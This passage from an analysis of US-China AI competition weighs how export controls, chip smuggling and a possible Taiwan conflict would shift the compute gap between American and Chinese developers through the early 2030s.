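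The paper sets out two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States closes the gaps in its controls and stops Chinese developers from copying its models. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, and China doesn't match the best 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States leaves the gaps open or relaxes the rules, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

China's chip production remains weak in both scenarios. In the second, Chinese developers stay close to American ones by renting, smuggling or buying American chips and by training on the outputs of American models. Huawei can even export older chips because foreign chips meet part of China's demand. A near-tie in AI in 2028 would therefore not mean that China had caught up in chip production.

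The ChinAI newsletter article *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs about China as doctrine and ignoring contrary evidence. The criticism has some merit on this question. Anthropic says there is little evidence that Chinese chips will challenge American leadership, but China could still be advancing faster than it would have without export controls. Nobody can directly observe how fast it would have advanced without them.

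On balance, the controls on machines and memory have probably delayed China so far, and should continue to do so until at least 2030. Their effect after that is less certain, because Chinese investments in EUV and hybrid bonding may pay off around then. The AI Futures Project's dates imply that strong enforcement could gain the United States five years or more. That enforcement would have to cover parts and servicing for machines China already owns, as well as sales of new ones.

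### A conflict over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan or a blockade of the island could change all these dates. Taiwan makes more than 90 per cent of the world's leading-edge chips, according to The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*. The article quotes a US intelligence assessment that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification.

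China's economy would suffer more than America's from a general chip shortage. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the US to semiconductor supply shocks, using tables of what each industry buys from others. American losses could still be severe. Jacobs, in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*, cites a 2022 industry estimate that losing Taiwan's chips would cut US output by 11 per cent.

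The estimate of exposure covers whole economies, but the position in AI compute is almost the opposite. American companies get nearly all their new AI chips from TSMC, while Huawei increasingly uses Chinese ones. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, argues that China's factories would probably keep running unless they were bombed. It adds that the United States could keep its lead if China still relied on foreign chips, because Washington would stop sales and crack down on smuggling while TSMC's Arizona factory kept operating.

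Chip production in Arizona may not help as much as the essay suggests. The Straits Times reports that chips made in the United States still have to go to Taiwan for final packaging. TSMC has agreed to add four more American plants by 2028, but the United States is expected to have only about 10 per cent of the world's chip production in 2030.

The effect would depend on when the conflict started. If it cut American additions by 90 per cent in 2027, the United States would still add about 6 million H100e, more than the one to two million from Chinese factories. The same cut in 2030 would leave it adding 11 million, against 20 million for China in the optimistic case. If American additions stayed that low while China's kept doubling, China's total stock would match America's in 2033 instead of 2036. But China would struggle to grow that fast during a war, because its chipmakers still need foreign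 machines and parts.

Export controls may also make a conflict slightly more likely. Taiwan's chip industry is supposed to discourage a Chinese attack because China needs its chips too. Lawfare argues that this protection may be weakening as Washington cuts China off from Taiwan's best chips. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, recommends that Washington instead use the AI industry's dependence on Taiwan to persuade both Beijing and Americans that stability there is worth preserving.
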